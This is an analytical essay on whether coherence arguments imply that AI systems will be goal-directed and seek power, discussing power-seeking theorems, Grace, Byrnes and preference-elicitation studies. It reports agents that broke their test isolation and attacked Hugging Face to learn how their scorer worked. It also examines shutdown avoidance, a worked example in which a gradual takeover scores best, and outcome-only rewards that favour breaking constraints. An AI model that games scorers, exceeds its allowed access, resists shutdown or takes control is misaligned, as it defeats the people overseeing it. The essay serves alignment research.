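One of the theorems Shah lists is by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. According to a commenter on his essay, the theorem's key assumption is that extra resources would let the agent get strictly more utility. Any optimal strategy then uses those resources. If the agent doesn't care what happens in some region but could use what's there to improve things elsewhere, it will use it up, even if people live there. Shah's twitching robot doesn't meet the assumption, because it already gets its highest possible score.

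In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) accept that some reward functions favour twitching or shutdown, but ask what most reward functions favour.

Suppose one move leads to a single final state, and another lets the agent choose among three. If we draw the values of the four final states independently from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the best. The second move is therefore best with probability 3/4.

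Turner and colleagues' method doesn't require a probability distribution. There are 24 ways to assign any four different values, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, to the final states. The highest value falls on the single state in six of these, so the other 18 favour the second move. In general, if the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, swapping the rewards of matching states turns any reward function that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger. So at least half of the rearrangements that favour one set over the other favour the larger.

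In this research, the power of a state is the reward per step that the agent could get after leaving it, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, because that is the average of the higher of two such numbers.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" considers shutdown for agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. Only the states that such an agent keeps visiting affect this average. Shutdown leaves the agent in one state forever, while staying on usually lets it choose among several states to remain in, so most reward functions favour staying on. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost is stuck on the "game over" screen, but a player who survives can reach thousands of other lasting patterns of states.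 Most reward functions therefore favour survival, though few resemble the game's actual scoring.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to many agents that don't choose optimally. The main requirement is that changing the values of the outcomes can redirect the agent's choice. Even an agent that always picks the worst final state would make the second move in our example with probability 3/4, because the lowest value is equally likely to fall on any of the four final states. The tendency comes from the number of outcomes behind each move, so it doesn't depend on the agent being good at getting what it wants.

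### One robot and three sets of outcomes

A prediction that comes from counting outcomes depends on what counts as an outcome. In the example with four final states, suppose that after the first move the agent can still press one of three buttons, none of which does anything. If we draw values for final states, the second move is still best with probability 3/4. But if we draw values for histories of actions, each button press leads to a different outcome, so three outcomes follow each move and the probability falls to 1/2.

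The lamp robot shows that the kind of history we use matters. Suppose both lamps are off, and the robot decides whether to unplug the panel, then makes three button presses. If it unplugs the panel, the lamps stay off whatever it presses. If it doesn't, the three presses always leave exactly one lamp lit.

| What counts as an outcome | Outcomes if unplugged | Outcomes if plugged in | Chance that staying plugged in is best |
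|---|---|---|---|
| The lamps at the end | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Everything the lamps do | 1 | 8 | 8/9 |
| The sequence of presses | 8 | 8 | 1/2 |

Turner has made the same comparison with a picture whose pixels the agent can flip. The prediction is strongest when outcomes are whole histories of what the lamps do, so caring about histories doesn't by itself make an agent unpredictable. The prediction disappears only when the result of a press that changes nothing still counts as a new outcome. If we then give every sequence of presses a random value, the best sequence has no pattern, and a perfect maximiser looks just like a robot that twitches at random.

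The toy theorem gives different results for the same robot depending on what counts as the outcome. If the outcome is everything the lamps do, different courses of action on the plugged-in panel never lead to the same outcome. The theorem then allows any sequence of presses, even though 8/9 is the highest figure in the table. If only the lamps at the end count, a robot that leaves the panel plugged in and always presses A must still value X and Y equally. But there is now a third final state, with both lamps dark, which the robot may value less. It therefore counts as a maximiser that prefers one lit lamp to none, even if it leaves the panel plugged in only because its arm can't reach the plug.

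Someone might reply that useless presses will rarely matter in practice, because few simple utility functions mention them. This combines a limit on complexity with a limit on outcomes, and it can restore part of the prediction. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the robot's values concern only the lamps at the end, and a 10 per cent chance that they concern the sequence of presses. Then staying plugged in is best with probability

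0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.65.

We can't derive the 90 per cent by counting outcomes. For a real system, we would have to base it on what we know about how people build and train such systems.

Turner and colleagues recognise a related limit in their own work. They count every rearrangement of a reward function equally, although some are more likely than others and designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

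Their theorems also apply only to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. The result about unlimited time describes where agents tend to end up rather than how they get there, and in one of their examples, seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. The researchers conjecture that far-sighted agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power takes it away from others.

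## What would make an AI system care about end results

To predict whether the lamp robot would leave its panel plugged in, we had to assume how likely it was to care about the final state of the lamps. No theorem gives that probability, so we have to estimate it from the process that produces an AI system and shapes its preferences.

Grace takes this approach in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She accepts Shah's point that any behaviour maximises some utility function, but objects that this point concerns only what is logically possible. A pressure towards coherence can leave every behaviour possible and still make some much more likely than others. She sees three sources of this pressure: an agent may have reason to reform its own preferences, the people or processes that produce agents may favour coherent ones, and coherent agents may outcompete incoherent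 ones.

### Reform, selection and competition

Grace discusses self-reform in most detail. An agent that is indifferent between a red ball and any number of blue balls from ten to fifteen might sell a red ball for ten blue ones and buy it back for fifteen. Grace expects an agent that corrects this to settle on a fixed price, such as twelve, and otherwise to change little. She thinks it is far less likely to end up wanting a particular sequence of purchases, or something unrelated, such as a ride on a dolphin.

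Grace also expects reform to make an agent more effective, because the agent stops working against itself. A company that cycles through three chief executives may try to expand into textiles one week and cut everything outside its main business the next. She concludes that agents under pressure to become coherent will usually become more goal-directed, and will rarely turn into something like Shah's twitching robot. She offers this as a plausible hypothesis.

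An agent that reforms itself to be coherent still distinguishes the same outcomes as before. Grace agrees that an agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days has no reason of its own to change, because its preferences don't conflict. Neither does a robot that really wants one exact sequence of twitches. Grace expects such robots to be rare, since AI systems with anything like preferences will probably start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points and clicks. Grace bases this expectation on what people build AI systems to do, not on coherence.

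People discussing Grace's essay found it useful to distinguish between going from no goals to weak goals and going from weak goals to strong ones. Pressure towards coherence contributes only to the second. AI Impacts likewise limits its conclusion to systems that already have some minimal level of goal-directedness. One participant suggested that Shah replace "imply" with "entail" in his essay's title, because in everyday speech "imply" often means only "make more likely". The title now uses "entail".

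A designer can object to preferences that the agent itself has no reason to change. In Grace's example, you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI system then buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The system is consistent, but together you have done worse than you could have. If you don't care about Tuesdays yourself, you have a reason to retrain it. Such retraining pushes the system to care about the outcomes that the designer distinguishes and manages to measure.

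Competition favours agents that look after whatever they need to survive. In a real-time strategy game, for example, players constantly build, move and lose units, but over a long game their resources matter most. An agent that wastes resources will tend to lose to one that doesn't. But two equally careful agents can collect energy for different purposes, such as keeping lamps lit or twitching for a million years. Competition might therefore not eliminate an agent that plans ahead so that it can keep twitching, though it would eliminate a robot that only twitches.

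Grace doesn't know how strong any of these pressures are. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, and they still make Allais's choices. She adds that human experience may be a poor guide to AI, because computers have quickly learned to do things that took humans far longer, and because how hard it is to become coherent depends on how an agent works. Humans may also have benefited from looking incoherent, since hypocrisy can help a social animal.

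### Grouping histories by what optimisers care about

If designers and selection processes shape agents, perhaps the differences they respond to can define the outcomes. A commenter on Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* proposed grouping two histories together if and only if no optimisation process in the part of the universe that we could ever interact with is likely to distinguish between them. An optimisation process could be a person, a company, a training algorithm or natural selection. The agent's utility function then assigns a number to each group. In the earlier notation, q maps each history to its group.

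Defining utility on groups of histories excludes Shah's example of a robot that twitches in a random sequence R. If nobody cares about the exact sequence, the history with R is in the same group as histories with other sequences, so no utility function on groups can rank it above them. Ngo's example of a book that has a reader every year for a thousand years remains a possible goal, because people care whether it succeeds.

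The difficulty is that the groups shrink as we add optimisers. A diner who can keep or swap a slice at each of three visits has eight possible evenings. If only two people have an interest, a waiter who earns a penny per swap and a cook who cares which slice the diner ends up with, there are four groups, one for each number of swaps. Adding a manager who cares whether the waiter is busy at the last visit makes six groups. Adding another who cares about the first visit puts each evening in its own group, even though each person's interest is simple. The diner is an optimiser too, and if we count the diner's interests, a diner who cares about the whole evening is enough to separate all eight.

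We could avoid this by counting only the process that produced the agent. That is close to the informal argument the commenter wanted to rescue, in which an optimisation process detects and corrects behaviour that is clearly a loss by the process's own measure. This approach restricts the agent's behaviour, but we can't say how without knowing what the process measures.

A commenter quoted Shah's remark that a claim about what nobody would build relies on facts about the builders, and added that coherence arguments don't help much once we rely on such facts. Shah later joined the discussion. He took Yudkowsky to be claiming that any intelligent agent maximises expected utility, and the commenter answered that the claim was about highly optimised agents, not all intelligent ones. On Arbital, Yudkowsky gave a 75 per cent probability that any agent powerful enough to affect humanity's survival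 will have been under strong and general optimisation pressure. Shah would have said at least 95 per cent, because nobody stumbles on a powerful agent by chance. But he wasn't sure what "optimised" meant, since Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route, is highly optimised and nobody expects it to have goals of its own.

### Training that grades results

In a 2026 reply to Shah's essay, Yudkowsky relies on this kind of pressure. He says strategies that run around in circles will score lower in almost any reinforcement learning environment that grades later results. Natural selection also penalizes such strategies in organisms, and he thinks this is why animals mostly behave as if they had ranked desires. He expects training to remove even an infinitely strong preference for histories full of circular trades, though an agent could have one in theory.

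His example is the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. He says that agents with infinitely strong preferences about arbitrary local decisions would have been too incoherent to carry it out.

One commenter replied that the argument for danger has two parts. The first is that "outcomes are what matters to the agent", where "outcomes" means end results. The second is that if they are, a sufficiently competent agent will gather resources and resist interference. Shah's essay shows that the second part isn't enough, because an agent could be extremely good at satisfying a desire to avoid all planning and act at random. The commenter accepts Yudkowsky's point about training as a perfectly good argument for the first part, especially for systems that learn from rewards given by an automatic check of their answers, but complains that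 Yudkowsky assumed it without argument in his earlier writings.

The two sides disagree less about future AI than about what follows from coherence. The commenter also expects powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about end results, but says that no theorem requires this, so people trying to make AI safe may be able to avoid it. Another participant defends Shah's title by noting that "coherent" could be defined as "effective at bringing about future results". Goal-directedness would then follow, but the argument would be partly circular.

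In a separate discussion, a defender of Yudkowsky's essay takes a middle position. They argue that we usually know something about an advanced system's goals before we apply any coherence argument, because we expect it to be useful at certain tasks and to cope with a wide range of obstacles. These expectations limit what the system could care about, and coherence arguments justify modelling it with probabilities and utilities only after those limits are in place. This is a reasonable way to use the arguments, but most of the prediction then comes from knowing what tasks the system is expected to do.

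Even when training grades only results, it removes circles only if they lower the grade. Suppose a robot has ten steps and needs two to deliver a parcel. If there are plenty of parcels, it can deliver five, but only three if it uses four steps to go in a circle, so training will discourage the circle. If only three parcels are waiting, the robot can deliver them all and still go round once, so a grade based on the number of deliveries won't discourage the circle. Time and computing power are usually limited, so Yudkowsky is probably right about large and frequent circles.

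The same pressure can remove preferences that people want an AI system to have. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) consider agents that act for people in the real world, for instance by making phone calls. Such an agent should respect business hours, complete any required authentication, and not keep calling someone who doesn't answer. A reward that depends only on results can't express these constraints, and breaking them often makes the agent look more successful.

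For example, suppose each call has a 20 per cent chance of reaching someone, independently of the others. One call succeeds 20 per cent of the time, while five calls succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67.

If the reward depends only on getting through, training favours the agent that calls five times. A preference for leaving people in peace concerns the course of events, and here it lowers the score, as going in circles did for the parcel robot. But designers can also grade the course of events. The full title of Li and Shi's paper recommends penalising the path and rewarding the outcome. So training favours whatever the grade depends on, not end results in general. Designers often grade end results because they are easier to check.

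Training also does not determine which preferences produce the behaviour it rewards. A robot that wants parcels to arrive, one that wants a high grade and one that has only learned useful habits could all deliver the same parcels during training. They would behave differently if they could raise their grades without delivering anything.

### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

The break-in raises the same question. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a *Brief independent investigation* of the agents' behaviour in August 2026. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

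This somewhat supports Yudkowsky. Hundreds of agents worked together towards something well beyond their next action, unlike a robot that twitches at random. An agent that wants a high score could use information about the scorer, and we would expect training that rewards high scores to produce such agents.

It is harder to say what the agents ultimately cared about. They may have wanted the score itself, or they may have wanted to complete the task and been unsure what counted as completing it. Either way, they would have wanted to understand the scorer. The agents that joined the attack ignored the restrictions on the test, so they apparently cared little about them. This fits Li and Shi's concern about rewarding only results, although METR's description of the motive doesn't explain how training produced it. About 500 agents did not join the attack, so whatever led the others to join wasn't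 enough to make every agent do so.

The incident is therefore evidence that current training can produce systems that pursue distant results. It is weaker evidence that their preferences are coherent, because a system can pursue one result effectively and still have circular preferences about others.

### Wanting a result and wanting people to stay in control

If training can grade both results and the way an agent achieves them, an AI system might care about both. Byrnes sketches such a system in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*. The system gives each possible plan one score for fitting the idea "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and another for fitting the idea "the humans will remain in control". It then combines the scores, perhaps as a weighted average, and chooses the best plan. The second idea covers the whole course of the plan, not only how it ends.

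Byrnes argues that the system wouldn't choose to change itself so that it no longer cared about human control, because a plan to do so would score badly on control, though it might still change itself by accident. He is less sure how the system would apply the idea of human control in very unfamiliar situations. It might notice that the idea no longer fits and ask a person for guidance, but he calls this a hard and open problem.

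One commenter found the sketch much too abstract and asked Byrnes to write it down mathematically for a simple toy environment. How the scores are combined makes a large difference, as three imaginary plans show:

| Plan | Paperclip score | Control score | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask permission for each factory | 6 | 9 | 7.5 | 54 |
| Take over at once | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Take over gradually | 100 | 1 | 50.5 | 100 |

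Both ways of combining the scores favour a gradual takeover. The commenter suspected that multiplying the scores would have bad results of this kind, and worried about an AI system taking many steps that each seem harmless but eventually leave people powerless. If we cap the paperclip score at 10, asking permission scores highest under both rules, with an average of 7.5 and a product of 54. But the system then has no reason to make more paperclips than the cap rewards. The commenter similarly asked whether a system that cares enough about being helpful to be safe would still be useful.

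The commenter also pointed out that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, had worked on the problem in more detail and failed to solve it. Byrnes had suggested that this work considered only utility functions over future states. Another commenter showed him that MIRI's paper defines utility over a first action, an observation and a second action, which together make up a complete history in the paper's example. Byrnes accepted the correction.

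He was less willing to accept that his idea has to be formalised before anyone takes it seriously. People understand "going to the football game" as a mixture of actions, expectations and results spread over an afternoon, and they can want to do it, although nobody knows how to express the idea mathematically. He expects future AI systems to be able to form such concepts and want the things they describe. He says he offered the sketch to answer the claim that this line of research can't work, not as a finished plan. By 2025 he had become somewhat more sceptical of a related proposal he had made two years earlier.

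People care about both results and how they get them, so this is a fair answer to someone who says that such an agent is impossible. It doesn't help much in predicting how a particular system would behave, because that depends on details Byrnes leaves open. Thornley's proposal for preferences only between histories of the same length is far more exact, but it leaves out the idea of human control that Byrnes wants to preserve.

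People also disagree about whether "the humans remain in control" describes what actually happens. One commenter argued that whether you can switch an AI system off depends on what would happen if you tried. If nobody ever presses the switch, a system that would have obeyed and one that wouldn't can produce the same history. Byrnes replied that he can rank three histories. In the best, he doesn't press the switch. In the next best, he presses it and the system turns off, and in the worst, he presses it and the system stays on. This ranking covers what the system should do in each case, but it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of system if he never presses the switch.

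### Whether mixed preferences would last

Byrnes accepts that an AI system that cares only about future paperclips will make more of them than one that also cares about human control. He regards this as an unavoidable fact about the world rather than a flaw in the design. A system that wants people to flourish is likewise at a disadvantage against one willing to remove oxygen from the atmosphere to keep its machines from rusting. He thinks a system with mixed preferences could still invent things, correct its own code and carry out long plans, since people have mixed preferences and invented rocket engines.

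This answer concerns capability, and the competitive pressure Grace describes could still favour systems with fewer scruples. Byrnes calls this the external competition argument for expecting ruthless AI systems that care only about results. He distinguishes it from an internal competition argument and a training argument. He thinks all three point in the right direction but none is airtight.

A comment under Shah's essay gives an argument of the internal kind. If part of an AI system is goal-directed, that part will tend to eliminate behaviour that doesn't serve its goal, until the whole system is goal-directed. Someone replied that this seems right, but that proving it would require an assumption about the other parts. In Byrnes's sketch, for example, the score for human control counts against any plan to remove that score.

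Jeremy Gillen's dialogue *context dependent consequentialism* examines a similar case. An AI that does research may have a goal that explains why it runs one experiment rather than another, but not why it runs an experiment instead of hacking the server. The other participant expects Gillen to object that training will select against such a system or that the system will change when it reflects on itself. Whether training selects against it depends on whether the grade includes a penalty for hacking and whether anyone notices the hacking.

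The objection about reflection is strongest when a system uses different utility functions in different situations. Suppose it uses u₁ at work and u₂ when people give it instructions. While it is using u₁, it has a reason to change its code so that it always uses u₁. The commenter who asked for a mathematical version of Byrnes's sketch raised this problem in a later discussion. Byrnes answered that a single utility function can include all of a system's preferences, so it doesn't need separate ones. This removes the conflict as long as the function also determines what the system should do when the two aims compete. The system then has no reason to change itself, and coherence doesn't push it toward caring only about results.

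In practice, Byrnes expects the pressure from training to be strong. In a note added to *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, he joins Yudkowsky in criticising people who think we can build very capable AI systems that never act on preferences about the distant future. In July 2026 Byrnes published the essay *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, where "RL" means reinforcement learning and "AGI" means an AI system with general abilities like a person's.

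Current language models may differ because they first learn to predict human writing and then learn from rewards. *interview with steven byrnes on his mainline takeoff* discusses the idea that this later training adds a "thin layer" of consequentialism. The interviewer had been surprised that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had become so capable while still being friendly and accepting correction. If the layer is thin, this good behaviour may be weak evidence of how future systems that learn mostly from rewards will behave.

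### Asking language models what they prefer

Researchers can also try to measure an existing system's preferences directly. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible situations and asked language models to choose between pairs of them. The prompt presented each description as an observation about the state of the world, asked which state the model would prefer, and required it to answer A or B. The researchers presented each pair in both orders so that a habit of choosing the first option would cancel out.

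A model may give different answers when asked the same question again, so the researchers fitted utilities that vary at random. Each situation x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. For example, if x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time. The 500 situations form 124,750 pairs, but the researchers could estimate the utilities from a fraction of them.

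More capable models gave more consistent answers, and the fitted utilities predicted those answers better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the preferences among three situations were circular. A model that chose at random between each of the three pairs would have circular preferences 25 per cent of the time, because two of the eight equally likely patterns are circular. In larger models, the utility of a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its possible results. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

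These results are evidence that the models' answers have a structure that nobody deliberately put there. But the low rate of circular answers is informative only because the researchers chose to treat a situation as the same outcome in every pair, whichever alternative the model turned down. If they had labelled each situation with its alternative, as Maurice does with staying at home, no set of answers could have been circular.

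Asking in both orders also excludes preferences about which letter to answer. Shah would describe a model that always answers A as perfectly maximising a utility function that rewards answering A. In this experiment, that model chooses each situation half the time, so it appears to be indifferent between all 500. The researchers have good reason to ignore the order, since they want to learn about the situations, but the requirement to be indifferent to order comes from them rather than the model.

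A model that must choose A or B might also pick each of two situations half the time, either because it regards them as equally good or because it is unable to rank them. Slightly improving one situation would normally distinguish these possibilities, as with the chocolate chips in the mint ice cream. But the difference may not show in the fitted formula, because a large variance can account for a lack of preference that persists after the improvement. If both variances are 100, raising one average by 1 changes the probability of choosing that situation only from 50 to about 53 per cent.

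Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that leading language models' answers to questions about values were unstable when the format of the questions changed. A model could therefore give a very consistent ranking in one format and a different ranking in another. This wouldn't be incoherent if the model cared about the format, but most people would take it as a sign that the test had failed to measure what the model cares about.

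The experiment also isn't designed to test whether a model cares about how states of the world come about, because the prompt asks about the states themselves. Testing that would require pairs of situations that end in the same way. For example, people might stay in control of an AI system throughout one situation, but lose control for ten years and then regain it in the other. A model that consistently chose the first would have a preference about the course of events, and the same formula would fit its answers just as well.
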